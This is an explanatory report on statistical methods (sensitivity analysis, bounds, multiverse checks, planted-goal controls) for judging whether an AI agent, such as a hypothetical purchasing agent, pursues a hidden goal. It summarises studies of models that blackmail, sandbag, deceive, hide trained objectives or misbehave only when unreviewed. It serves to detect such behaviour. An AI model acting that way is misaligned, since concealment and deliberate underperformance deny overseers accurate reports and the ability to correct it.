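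Finally, some incidents cannot be repeated. To rerun one, an investigator needs the original model, the full record of what it read and did, and a copy of the files it could change. Outside services that the agent contacted may have changed since, so researchers often have to simulate them, as Anthropic did for its cybersecurity incidents. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) finds little work on preserving evidence when investigators can see only a model's inputs and outputs, or on keeping that evidence trustworthy as it passes between organisations. The company with the purchasing agent may have only this level of access, because it rents its model from a developer. If the developer retires that model, the company can replay last year's orders only on a successor, which may have different preferences.

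## Sensitivity analysis and bounds

Careful checking usually leaves some error in the baseline, and some incidents cannot be rerun. Researchers can then use sensitivity analysis to work out how wrong the baseline would have to be to overturn the conclusion, which is more useful than asking whether it is wrong at all. Epidemiologists and economists developed the main tools for studies of people. Applying them to an AI agent's suspected goal, as in the purchasing calculations below, is a proposal and not an established practice.

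### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest error in the baseline that would overturn the conclusion. The investigator's program gave supplier A 20% of the orders and the purchasing agent gave it 35%, so the breakdown point is 15 percentage points, or 60 orders. If an agent with no goal of its own would also have given A 35%, there would be no deviation to attribute to a preference.

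Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski introduced this form of the idea in 1995. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) describes it as reversing the usual order of work. Researchers start from a conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that would still support it, rather than combining data with assumptions to see what conclusion follows.

The breakdown point therefore depends on the exact conclusion. *confoundvis* (2026), which describes a software package for sensitivity analysis, distinguishes the error that would remove an effect from the smaller error that would make it too small to matter. If the company would act only on a preference worth at least 5 points, a baseline error of just over 10 points would change its decision. Sampling error lowers the threshold too. The agent's true share could plausibly be as low as 30.3%, so a baseline error of about 10 points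 would leave a residual that chance could explain.

A conclusion that clears the agent also has a breakdown point. Once the baseline includes the late-delivery penalty, the residual falls to 2.5 points, and the managers might conclude that any preference is worth less than 5 points. That conclusion fails if the new baseline is 2.5 points too high, which is a smaller error than it would take to overturn the original conclusion against the agent. A reward for spreading orders among suppliers would overturn it, because it would lower A's neutral share by 5 points.

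### Two errors at once

An investigator who checks each possible omission separately may find that none of them reaches 15 points, although two of them together do. Suppose the late-delivery penalty applies to a fraction *u* of the orders and raises A's share of those orders by 25 points. Suppose also that the line in the system prompt about close offers adds *g* points to A's overall share. If the two effects simply add up, the residual disappears when:

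25 × *u* + *g* = 15

The line needs to add only 2.5 points if the penalty applies to half the orders, but 10 if it applies to a fifth of them. Masten and Poirier call the set of such combinations a breakdown frontier. Below the frontier, part of the deviation remains for a goal to explain. On or above it, the evidence is inconclusive, but this doesn't show that the agent has no goal.

A stronger claim moves the frontier inwards. To claim that the agent's preference is worth at least 5 points, the investigator has to argue that 25 × *u* + *g* is at most 10. Masten and Poirier found a similar pattern when they re-examined data on former child soldiers in Uganda and their later wages. Sufficiently weak conclusions still held when two assumptions failed together, but some stronger conclusions depended heavily on one of those assumptions.

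### The E-value

A breakdown point in percentage points does not show what kind of omitted incentive could produce an error that large. The E-value helps with this. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, devised it for medical studies in which an unmeasured confounder (a factor linked to both the treatment and the outcome) might explain the result.

In one of their examples, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as babies fed only breast milk. The study had not recorded whether the mothers smoked. Smoking could make a baby's death more likely, and it could also be more common among mothers who use formula. If the first ratio is at most *a* and the second at most *b*, smoking can change the observed ratio by at most a factor of:

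*B* = (*a* × *b*) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

If smoking made death four times as likely and was twice as common among mothers using formula, *B* would be 8 / 5 = 1.6. Adjusting for smoking would then leave a ratio of at least 3.9 / 1.6, or about 2.4, so smoking could not fully explain the result.

The E-value is the strength at which it could, if both ratios were equal. Setting *a* = *b* = E and *B* equal to the observed risk ratio, RR, gives:

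E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the babies, E is 7.2. For the purchasing agent, RR is 35 / 20 = 1.75, so E is 1.75 + √(1.75 × 0.75), or about 2.9.

Suppose first that the 20% came from a second agent in a similar firm. An omitted incentive could then explain the whole difference if it was 2.9 times as common among the first agent's orders and made an order 2.9 times as likely to go to A. If it was only twice as common, it would have to make an order seven times as likely to go to A. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend an E-value for the confidence limit nearest to no effect. With 400 orders for each agent, that limit is a ratio of about 1.4, and its E-value is 2.1.

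The figure of 2.9 is misleading for the comparison with the investigator's program. A program never responds to an incentive that it leaves out, so the incentive is present in some of the agent's choices and in none of the program's, which makes the ratio *b* infinite. As *b* grows, *B* approaches *a*, so an omitted incentive might need to make an order only 1.75 times as likely to go to A. The late-delivery penalty raises A's chance of getting an urgent order from 20% to 45%. That is a factor of 2.25, which exceeds 1.75, but an investigator who compared it with 2.9 would wrongly dismiss the penalty.

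### What "could explain" leaves open

An incentive may be strong enough to explain a result but apply to too few decisions to do so. A factor of 2.25 could in principle reduce the observed ratio from 1.75 to 0.78, which would mean that the agent gave A less business than it should have. But the penalty applied to only half the agent's orders. Accounting for this gives a corrected baseline of 32.5% and a ratio of 35 / 32.5, or 1.08.

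*Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) shows that a confounder can be strong enough to explain an association and still be unlikely to do so. Researchers had linked antidepressants to miscarriage with a risk ratio of 1.41. They concluded that heavy drinking could explain the association, because it could bias the ratio by a factor of up to 2.6. *Inverse Confounding Analysis* assumed illustrative rates for drinking, antidepressant use and miscarriage, and examined the combinations of the three that were consistent with those rates and the observed ratio. Alcohol explained the association in only 16% of them. That percentage depends on the further assumption that every combination is equally likely.

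VanderWeele and Ding decline to set a threshold for a large E-value, but they note that in medicine and social science, factors that double or triple both the treatment and the outcome are uncommon. No comparable record exists for AI agents. In one experiment, removing a single request from a prompt reduced Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%, a factor of almost five. Sentences in a system prompt may ordinarily have associations that would be remarkably strong in a study of diet.

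VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, add that E-values are most useful when there is a single known unmeasured factor, or when researchers have adjusted for every factor they know of. If three or four important factors are missing, even a large E-value would provide little evidence. For example, the purchasing agent may face a hidden penalty, an office custom and an unread instruction at the same time. VanderWeele and Mathur also suspect that researchers tend to report E-values when the results are favorable. Of 87 reviewed articles that used E-values, 33 gave one only for the estimate and left out the smaller one for the confidence interval.

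### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, measure the strength of an omitted factor by how much variation it explains. Their robustness value applies to linear regression results, and an investigator can calculate it from two numbers that regression software reports.

For the purchasing agent, the regression covers 800 choices, 400 by the agent and 400 by the program. Each choice counts as 1 if it went to A and 0 if it did not. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, 15 / 3.1, or about 4.8. The regression estimates two numbers, so it has 798 degrees of freedom. Then:

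*f* = *t* / √(degrees of freedom) = 4.8 / √798 ≈ 0.17

RV = ½ × (√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²) ≈ 0.16

An omitted incentive can explain away the 15 points if it accounts for at least 16% of the variation in whether an order goes to A, after allowing for who made the choice, and at least 16% of the variation in who made the choice. The second percentage measures how well one could guess from the incentive alone whether the agent or the program placed the order. An incentive below 16% on both counts is too weak to explain away the 15 points. One that accounts for about 9.6% of each kind of variation would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant at the usual 5% level.

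The late-delivery penalty is above the line on one count and below it on the other. Suppose 95 of the 140 orders that went to A were urgent. The penalty then explains 33% of the variation in who made the choice, because it never affects the program, but only 4% of the remaining variation in the orders. For such cases Cinelli and Hazlett give a formula for the bias itself:

bias = √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × *s*_Y / *s*_D

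R²_Y is the 4% and R²_D is the 33%. The last two terms are the standard deviation of the outcome after allowing for who chose, which is 0.44, and the standard deviation of who chose, which is 0.50. The bias is 0.142 × 0.88 = 0.125, or 12.5 points, which matches the result from the simpler omitted-variable formula. To remove all 15 points, the penalty would have had to explain about 6% of the remaining variation in the orders instead of 4%.

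Collecting more orders would strengthen the evidence against chance as an explanation, but it would not make the result more robust in this sense. With ten times as many orders, *t* would rise to about 15, but *f* would stay at 0.17 because the square root of the degrees of freedom would rise in the same proportion.

### Benchmarking against a known incentive

Whether 16% is a lot depends on which incentives could plausibly be missing. Researchers often judge this by benchmarking, which means comparing a possible missing factor with one they have measured. Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate this with a survey from Darfur, where people injured in attacks on their villages were more in favour of peace than their neighbours. The robustness value was 13.9%. Critics might suspect that some unrecorded trait made people both more likely to be injured and more inclined towards peace.

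The attackers knew almost nothing about individual villagers but singled out women for sexual violence, so gender was probably the best predictor of who came to harm within a village. An unrecorded trait as strongly related to injury and attitudes as gender would still leave 77% of the estimated effect. A trait three times as strong would leave 32%, so a critic who thinks the whole effect is spurious has to propose an even stronger one.

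The same exercise can mislead an investigator of the purchasing agent. Suppose the written rule includes a small bonus for suppliers that send electronic invoices, and removing it from the program lowers A's share by 1 point, from 20% to 19%. A hidden incentive would have to be 15 times as strong as this bonus to explain the residual, which sounds implausible. But the multiple is large only because the bonus is weak. The late-delivery penalty changes A's share by 12.5 points, so a hidden incentive would need to be only 1.2 times as strong as that penalty to explain the same residual.

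Cinelli and Hazlett call the choice of benchmark a moral hazard, since anyone who wants a result to look robust can choose a weak one. They accept a benchmark only if there is a good argument that it is among the strongest influences, as there was for gender in their Darfur example. An investigator can rarely make that argument about a company's written incentives. At Lincoln Electric, a welding firm, for example, the bonus based on managers' opinions was about as large as the pay set by a fixed formula.

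Even a well-chosen benchmark can mislead if the calculation is wrong. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated data in which a treatment had no effect and two factors, one measured and one not, were equally strong. A regression that left out the unmeasured factor gave an effect of 0.5. The common informal method takes the measured factor's strength straight from that regression. Adjusting for an equally strong hidden factor this way still left an effect of 0.31, when the correct answer was zero, because omitting the hidden factor had also distorted the apparent strength of the measured one. Cinelli and Hazlett's own method corrects for this.

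There is also no single definition of one factor being as important as another, and *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that each definition leads to a different check. More basically, *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that the bias from observed factors need not be informative about the bias from unobserved ones.

Benchmarking still helps show what people must believe to accept a conclusion. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) applies it to an estimate of a minimum wage's effect. Hidden factors comparable to the measured ones were too weak to explain the estimate away. Under more pessimistic assumptions about how hidden factors operate, ones comparable to region, median income or race could explain it away. Someone who accepts the estimate is therefore rejecting the possibility that such factors exist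 and operate in that way.

### From a single estimate to a range

An investigator can report every conclusion about an agent's goals that fits the data as the baseline varies within stated limits, rather than test a single conclusion. These conclusions form the identified set. Manski (2026) explains this approach, called partial identification, in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. The set is useful if it excludes some possibilities, even when it contains more than one conclusion.

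Missing data give the simplest example. Suppose a company placed 420 orders, the records of 20 are lost, and 140 of the remaining 400 went to A. If none of the lost orders went to A, its share was 33.3%, and if all of them did, its share was 38.1%. The true share lies between these figures whatever the reason for the loss. Researchers more often assume that the lost orders resemble the others and report a single figure of 35%. That figure is more precise, but the assumption may be false.

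For the purchasing agent, the unknown is the share of orders that an agent without a goal of its own would have given A. Without any assumptions, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the unexplained effect could be anywhere from −65 to 35 points. Each added assumption narrows the range, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting by how much. The table does this, with each row keeping the assumptions of the rows above it.

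| Added assumption | A's share under the baseline | Unexplained effect, in points | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | −65 to 35 | −70 to 40 |
| Whatever the program omits can only favour A | 20% to 100% | −65 to 15 | −70 to 21 |
| The program omits nothing except, possibly, the late-delivery penalty | 20% to 32.5% | 2.5 to 15 | −4 to 21 |
| The penalty applied to at least half the urgent orders | 26.25% to 32.5% | 2.5 to 8.75 | −4 to 15 |
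| The penalty applied to all urgent orders, and the agent responded fully | 32.5% | 2.5 | −4 to 9 |

Under Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. The second row's assumption is false if the company rewards the agent for spreading its orders. The third row's assumption narrows the range the most and is the hardest to defend. It excludes any effect of the office custom or the line in the system prompt, although that line alone could put A's share anywhere from about 26% to 43%, depending on how the agent reads "close". Raising the upper limit to 42.5% would widen the range from 2.5–15 points to −7.5–15 points, which includes zero, so the evidence for a preference would disappear.

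The last two assumptions are easier to justify, because the investigator can partly check them. The scoring software's log would show which orders carried the penalty, but it is harder to establish whether the agent knew about the penalty and gave it full weight. The single figure in the last row depends on every assumption in the table being true, even though it looks like the most informative answer.

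### Adding chance to the range

The ranges in the third column assume that the 400 orders are perfectly representative. To allow for chance, the investigator can extend each end by about two standard errors. The standard error here is between 3.1 and 3.3 points. It is larger than the 2.4 points for the agent's share alone because a different set of orders would also have changed how often A was the cheapest. In the third row, the lower end falls from 2.5 to about −4 and the upper end rises from 15 to about 21. Since this range includes zero, the data do not rule out an agent with no preference for A.

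Guido Imbens and Manski showed in 2004 that a slightly shorter extension is enough when the identified set is wide. The true value can't be at both ends, so the investigator needs to guard against error at only one. Multiplying the standard error by 1.65 instead of 1.96 gives a range of about −3 to 20, which still includes zero.

More data would shrink the part of the range that comes from chance. With 4,000 orders and the same percentages, the range in the third row would run from about 0.4 to 17 points. It would then exclude zero, but only if the upper limit of 32.5% is right to within half a point. The 12.5 points between the original ends would remain because they come from not knowing about the penalty.

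### Bounds on a comparison

Bounds can also relax the assumptions behind comparisons. When the investigator swapped the suppliers' names, A's name added 9 points for the purchasing agent and 3 for an agent built on another model. The 6-point difference measures a preference only if both agents would have responded equally to the name without one, and there is no reason to expect their responses to match exactly.

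*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes how Manski and John Pepper handled the same difficulty in studies of capital punishment and gun laws. Researchers had assumed, for instance, that crime in two groups of states would have changed by the same amount without the law. Manski and Pepper assumed instead that the two changes would have differed by no more than δ. If the two agents' responses to a name could differ by up to 4 points for reasons unrelated to any preference, the preference accounts for between 2 and 10 points. The breakdown point, where the range first includes zero, is a δ of 6. Even if the investigator runs every order ten times in each version, sampling error lowers it to about 3.

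An analyst can impose several such assumptions together. Sometimes no answer satisfies all of them, which means at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

### Acting on a range

A company can act without settling on a single answer. Manski favours the minimax-regret rule. Under this rule, the company works out how far each action would fall short of the best one available in every possible case, then chooses the action whose worst shortfall is smallest.

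Suppose each point of unjustified preference costs the company $4,000 a year, and retraining the agent would remove the preference for $40,000. The company plans for one year and treats the whole unexplained effect, 2.5 to 15 points, as preference. If it leaves the agent alone and the effect is 15 points, it loses $60,000 when it could have spent $40,000, a regret of $20,000. If it retrains and the effect is 2.5 points, it spends $40,000 to avoid a $10,000 loss, a regret of $30,000. Leaving the agent alone has the smaller maximum regret, so the minimax-regret rule favours it.

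If the company might also be rewarding the agent for spreading its orders, the baseline could be as low as 15% and the effect as high as 20 points. The worst regret from doing nothing then rises to $40,000, and the rule favours retraining. The decision depends on the upper end of the range, so the company should next find out whether such a reward exists.

### An unexplained effect without a name

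None of these calculations identifies a goal, because the unexplained effect includes the agent's mistakes and anything else the assumptions wrongly exclude. A preference for A, a mistaken belief about A's parts and a habit of choosing the first name on a list would all give the same risk ratio, robustness value and range.

The methods also do not correct for how the investigator chose A. If the investigator compared the agent's orders with the baseline for 20 suppliers and pursued the largest gap, that gap will tend to overstate the agent's preference. VanderWeele and Ding similarly warn about researchers who run many tests and report only the significant ones.

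The limits rest on judgement. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) observes that sensitivity analysis usually requires people to judge directly how large a bias is plausible, which is much of what they were unsure about. Cinelli and Hazlett set no threshold for a good robustness value. A value of 15% might be convincing when researchers know exactly how people came to receive a treatment. It would be hard to find reassuring in a poorly understood setting, where nobody could credibly rule out hidden factors of that strength. The purchasing agent's 16% is hard to find reassuring for the same reason until someone has read the scoring software and the prompt.

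Manski concedes that he cannot define credibility, and notes that the Oxford English Dictionary defines "credible" as believable and "believable" as credible. Part of the problem is that under a limit such as 32.5%, a baseline of 32% counts as fully possible and one of 33% as impossible. Dominitz and Manski propose grading each possibility from 0 to 1 instead. An investigator could give full weight to baselines between 20% and 32.5% and less weight to higher ones. This represents the investigator's doubt more accurately, but someone still has to choose the grades.

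Despite this, the calculations change what each side has to show. Someone who blames a hidden incentive has to name one strong enough to account for 15 points, which rules out many casual excuses, while someone who blames the agent has to explain why an incentive that strong is unlikely to exist.

### Uses on AI systems so far

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that applies an E-value, a robustness value or a breakdown point to an AI agent's suspected goal. The nearest work uses AI as a research tool. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini could calculate and interpret E-values, and found that they could help when given structured prompts. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) used four language models' ratings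 of how exposed different jobs are to AI, and reported ranges for the effect on employment because the ratings contain errors.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* is closer to this report's subject. It argues that a finite number of tests may not identify a model's objective. In terms of partial identification, the identified set may still contain more than one objective after testing, and narrowing it requires an assumption that rules some of them out.

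The work most directly useful to an investigator is *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, in which Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) ask what share of cases truly belongs to one of two classes when language models supply the labels and their errors may be related. Without further restrictions, the share could be anything from 0% to 100%, no matter how many models researchers use or how many times they prompt each one. The range narrows when researchers have outside information about how accurate the labels are.

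Labelling errors matter because investigators increasingly use AI to read transcripts. In the study of the Hugging Face attack, for example, AI labelled 97 of 100 agents as interested in the scorer and 21 as mentioning help for others, and the investigators had not checked these labels in detail. If up to 10 labels on each question are wrong, the true numbers lie between 87 and 100 for the scorer and between 11 and 31 for helping. The finding that more agents expressed interest in the scorer than mentioned helping others would hold even if 37 labels on each question were wrong, all in the unfavourable direction. People could check a random sample of the transcripts by hand to see whether the error rate could plausibly be higher than that.

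## Checks across rival baselines and on agents with known goals

In a sensitivity analysis, the investigator starts from one baseline and works out how wrong it could be. Often, though, several complete baselines are defensible, and the result depends on which one the investigator chooses. Psychologists have the same problem when they prepare data for analysis, and some now report the results of every reasonable choice together.

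### Six baselines for one agent

Before analysing a survey, researchers have to decide which participants to exclude and how to group their answers. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, pointed out that each combination of reasonable decisions produces a different data set. They called these data sets together a multiverse and recommended analysing all of them. Using a study of whether women's fertility affects their religious and political attitudes, they showed that analysing only one version of the data could mislead.

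Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, describe a closely related method. A specification is one complete set of analytic choices. The researcher lists every specification that is justified in theory, statistically valid and not a duplicate of another, then plots the results to see which choices matter. Finally, the researcher runs a joint statistical test of all the specifications. Simonsohn and colleagues retested three published findings, on discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and on hurricanes with female names. One was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

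For an AI agent, each baseline is a specification. The known facts about the purchasing agent, which gave supplier A 35% of its orders, support at least six specifications.

| Baseline | Predicted share for A | Residual, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Line in the prompt, with "close" meaning within 3% | 35% | 0 |
| The staff's practice since the shortage | 34% | 1 |
| Written rule plus late-delivery penalty | 32.5% | 2.5 |
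| Written rule, penalty and a reward for spreading orders | 27.5% | 7.5 |
| Line in the prompt, with "close" meaning within 1% | 26.25% | 8.75 |
| Written rule only | 20% | 15 |

The standard error is about 3 points, so chance could easily explain the three smallest residuals but not the three largest. The investigator should report all six and note that changing only the definition of "close" moves the residual by almost 9 points.

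A deviation that shows up under half the baselines does not therefore have a 50% chance of being real. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, warn against this "illusion of probability", a term they take from an earlier review. The baselines are not equally likely to be right, and one discovery can eliminate several of them. If the scoring software turns out to contain the late-delivery penalty, every baseline without it is wrong, however many there are.

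The baselines may also suit different questions. The written rule shows how far the agent departs from its official scoring, while the staff's practice shows how far it departs from human buyers. If the staff favour A for private reasons and the agent has picked up their preference, its residual against the staff's practice will be close to zero despite the preference. Rohrer and colleagues note that mixing such questions makes the answer to any one of them look more uncertain than it is.

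People can also disagree about what belongs on the list. Rohrer and colleagues describe two groups of researchers who analysed the same three data sets on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One group concluded that any association was small. The other made different choices, looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association. A manager who wanted to clear the purchasing agent could fill the list with generous readings of "close", which is another reason to write down the baselines in advance.

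### When every baseline omits the same thing

Suppose the investigator has not yet discovered the penalty, the line in the prompt or the staff's custom, and tries six versions of the program. Each version either includes or omits a small bonus for electronic invoices and uses one of three ways to choose between equally cheap offers. The predicted share for A ranges from 19% to 21%, so the residual is always between 14 and 16 points.

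This finding is less robust than it looks, because all six versions omit a penalty that raises A's share by 12.5 points. Including it would leave residuals of 1.5 to 3.5 points. The narrow spread across versions shows only that invoices and ties matter little. A joint test would not reveal the problem either, because it can rule out chance but not an incentive missing from every version.

The six baselines all come from one reading of one written rule, so if each has a 30% chance of missing a major incentive, the chance that all six miss one is close to 30%. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%.

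Agreement across baselines is stronger evidence when the baselines come from people who know different things. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) recommends collecting analysis options from many people, because a single analyst can add or omit them selectively. The company could separately ask a software engineer, a buyer and a supplier what a neutral agent would do. This would not help if all three had read only the written rule.

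### Scoring the same answers again

So far the agent's behaviour has been easy to measure, because an order either went to A or did not. Researchers who study dishonesty or malice usually need a judge, often another language model, to classify what an agent wrote. The choice of judge can change the result as much as the choice of baseline can.

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) measured this for emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, and it starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

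They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 harmless exchanges about unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. They then collected 150 answers to each of eight open questions. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values, and a coherent answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment. Rescoring the same answers gave four different rates of misalignment.

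| Judge | Boundary scores not counted | Boundary scores counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.0% | 12.9% |

The highest rate is more than three times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same throughout. Gupta and colleagues removed part of this variation by averaging the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking its single most likely score. The average is rarely exactly 30, so the treatment of boundary scores no longer mattered, and the rate was 5.88% either way. The choice of judge still matters, and they recommend against comparing rates from different judges.

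### Why zero is the wrong baseline

The training data behind the 5.88% rate contained nothing harmful. A second data set, of 200 ordinary questions and answers with references to excrement, produced a rate of 4.52%. Harmless but unusual data can therefore produce a rate of about 5%. A researcher who found that rate after fine-tuning a model on insecure code, and compared it with zero, would attribute all of it to the insecure code and miss this other possible cause.

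For comparison, Gupta and colleagues cite a rate of 4.01% for a model that another group trained on deliberately bad code. The two groups' methods may differ, so the comparison does not show that bad code has no effect. A fair test would use the same judge and questions, and harmless data as unusual as the bad code.

Gupta and colleagues' result shows only that a rate as high as 5.88% can arise without malicious training data. The 5.88% does not necessarily consist of false alarms, since the harmless training may really have weakened the model's safeguards. It may also have damaged the model's general ability or led it to adopt a different persona, and Gupta and colleagues leave all these explanations open.

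They also checked DeceptionBench, a published test of whether models deceive people. In 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt omitted a fact that the judge relied on. In one scenario, a wealthy client asks the model to help prove a charitable donation to the tax authority. Only the judge's notes mention that no donation took place. If the model believes the client, it would be judged deceptive, because the scoring relies on the false assumption that the model knows the truth.

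### Matching the claim to the design

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim, each of which needs its own evidence.

- Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a stated setting, according to a stated scorer. The purchasing agent's 35% is behavioural evidence.
- Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has an effect that matters in realistic use. The company would have this if the extra orders raised its costs across different months and types of part.
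- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens. "The agent favours A" is a causal claim, so the investigator has to change something and test the other explanations.

A study can support a causal claim without first showing any harm. Gupta and colleagues say the common mistake is to describe a model's intentions when the study has only recorded its behaviour.

One objection is that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous when the possible harm is severe. Calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation, and that their standards apply to what researchers claim to have shown. The company could therefore cap A's share of orders today without accusing the agent of anything.

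### Agents with a planted goal

Even a well-designed causal investigation may reach the wrong answer, and an investigator can't tell how often this happens from cases where nobody knows the truth. *Model Incrimination*, for example, had to rely on agreement between experiments. Researchers can check their methods on agents whose goals they know, just as medical laboratories check a test on samples whose contents they know.

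A positive control is a case where the thing sought is known to be present, such as a model trained to have a hidden objective. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in the automated scoring used for training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the fourth team was the only one without access to the training data. A company that rents its purchasing agent from a developer would usually lack that access too.

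Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. On the hardest type of model, its success rate averaged 22.2% across tools.

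These figures measure only detection. An attempt counts as a success if any of the ten guesses is right, so up to nine can be false accusations. An investigator who had the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time. The AI investigator did not have the list, but the example shows that a high detection rate can come with many false accusations. Every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the set can't be used to measure how often the investigator would accuse a model that has none.

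One of the tools altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, but the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

A positive control also needs checking, because if a model lacks the behaviour its makers intended, an investigator who finds nothing may be right. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used seven smaller models from the AuditBench collection after filtering out those that did not show their planted behaviour clearly enough.

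### Agents that do the same thing innocently

A negative control is a case that lacks what the investigator is looking for, preferably one that appears to have it. In a test for hidden goals, this could be a model that behaves as though it had a hidden goal, but does so by mistake or because of an incentive the investigator can't see.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included such controls in a blind test. One team prepared five models. Two had learned to underperform deliberately, and three were benign but could have odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to tell them apart. In the first phase, the second team identified one of the two underperforming models and misclassified all three benign ones. In the second phase, when it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

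Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are too few to estimate error rates. But if the first-phase rates were typical, an accusation would be evidence that a model was benign, because the team accused benign models more often than guilty ones.

Gupta and colleagues ran a similar check on two probes, which are simple programs designed to detect deception from a model's internal activity. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of false but honest answers as deceptive, including sarcastic remarks, replies in a game of "wrong answers only" and lines recited by an actor. The probes did better on translations and paraphrases of deceptive statements, with false alarm rates below 36%.

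The false alarm rate strongly affects how much an accusation is worth. Suppose, as before, that 2% of agents have a goal of their own, and that an investigation detects 60% of such goals. If it also accuses 5% of innocent agents, the probability that an accused agent has a goal is:

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 20%

With a false alarm rate of 1%, the probability is 55%, but establishing a rate that low requires testing many innocent agents as controls. If an investigator tests 20 innocent agents and accuses none, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 14%, which would make the probability only 8%. Showing that the probability is at least one half, with the same level of confidence, would take about 245 innocent agents with no false alarms.

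### Testing the whole inference

The company could build its own controls from four copies of the purchasing agent. It would train the first to favour A and deny doing so, and subject the second to the hidden late-delivery penalty. It would add the line about close offers to the third copy's prompt, and give the fourth a faulty price list that makes A look cheaper than it is. It would then adjust the details until each copy gives A about 35% of its orders.

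Investigators receive the order records and the written rule without knowing which copy is which. They build a baseline, run whatever comparisons they like, and report whether the agent has a goal of its own. This tests the baseline as well as the later analysis. An investigator who received a perfect baseline could do well in the exercise and still fail at a real company.

The innocent copies count as innocent only if the original model has no preference for A. The company can check this by running that model at a test firm with no penalty, no prompt line and correct prices. If the model has no preference for A, it should give A about 20%.

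*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a similar test with two models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and the other by mistake. The investigator has to write a report that incriminates only the first, and a third party judges whether the report succeeds.

The post describes a rough trial in which two models each have to repay a friend $500 for a holiday. One has a secret instruction to send the money to an account whose address differs from the friend's by a single letter. The other does the task normally, and the researchers then edit its record so that the wrong address appears everywhere. Both records show the money going to the wrong account, but only the first model meant to send it there.

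This version has two weaknesses. First, an investigator might tell the cases apart by looking for the correct address, which appears in only one record, without learning anything about motives. Second, the first model's aim comes from its prompt, so it is not the model's own goal. Training the aim into the model would be a better test.

Kane and colleagues come close to this with five pairs of models. One model in each pair behaves badly only when its prompt indicates that nobody will review its answers, and the other never learned to do so. Ten methods of provoking the bad behaviour produced it equally often in both. The researchers then trained all the models on open examples of the behaviour, changing only 5% of each model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models with the hidden behaviour learned faster than their partners to show it openly.

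This reveals a disposition that ordinary questioning missed, but not the reason for it. An agent that favours A and an agent that learned to avoid late deliveries might both learn quickly from examples of choosing A. To tell them apart, the examples would need to include some where A is the less punctual supplier.

### Whether planted goals are too easy to find

A planted goal may be easier to detect than one that arises by accident in ordinary training. If so, success on planted goals would give false confidence. There is good evidence for this concern. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 specially trained models with that of their originals as they processed random web text. The differences revealed what the models had learned. For example, when the researchers amplified the difference in a model trained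 on false facts about baking, it answered unrelated requests with baking instructions. An AI investigator given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only ask questions.

Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed these traces, but this may not work reliably. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, by seven methods, and kept the strength of each quirk about the same. In eight comparisons using one tool for reading internal activity, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier in two and had little effect in four.

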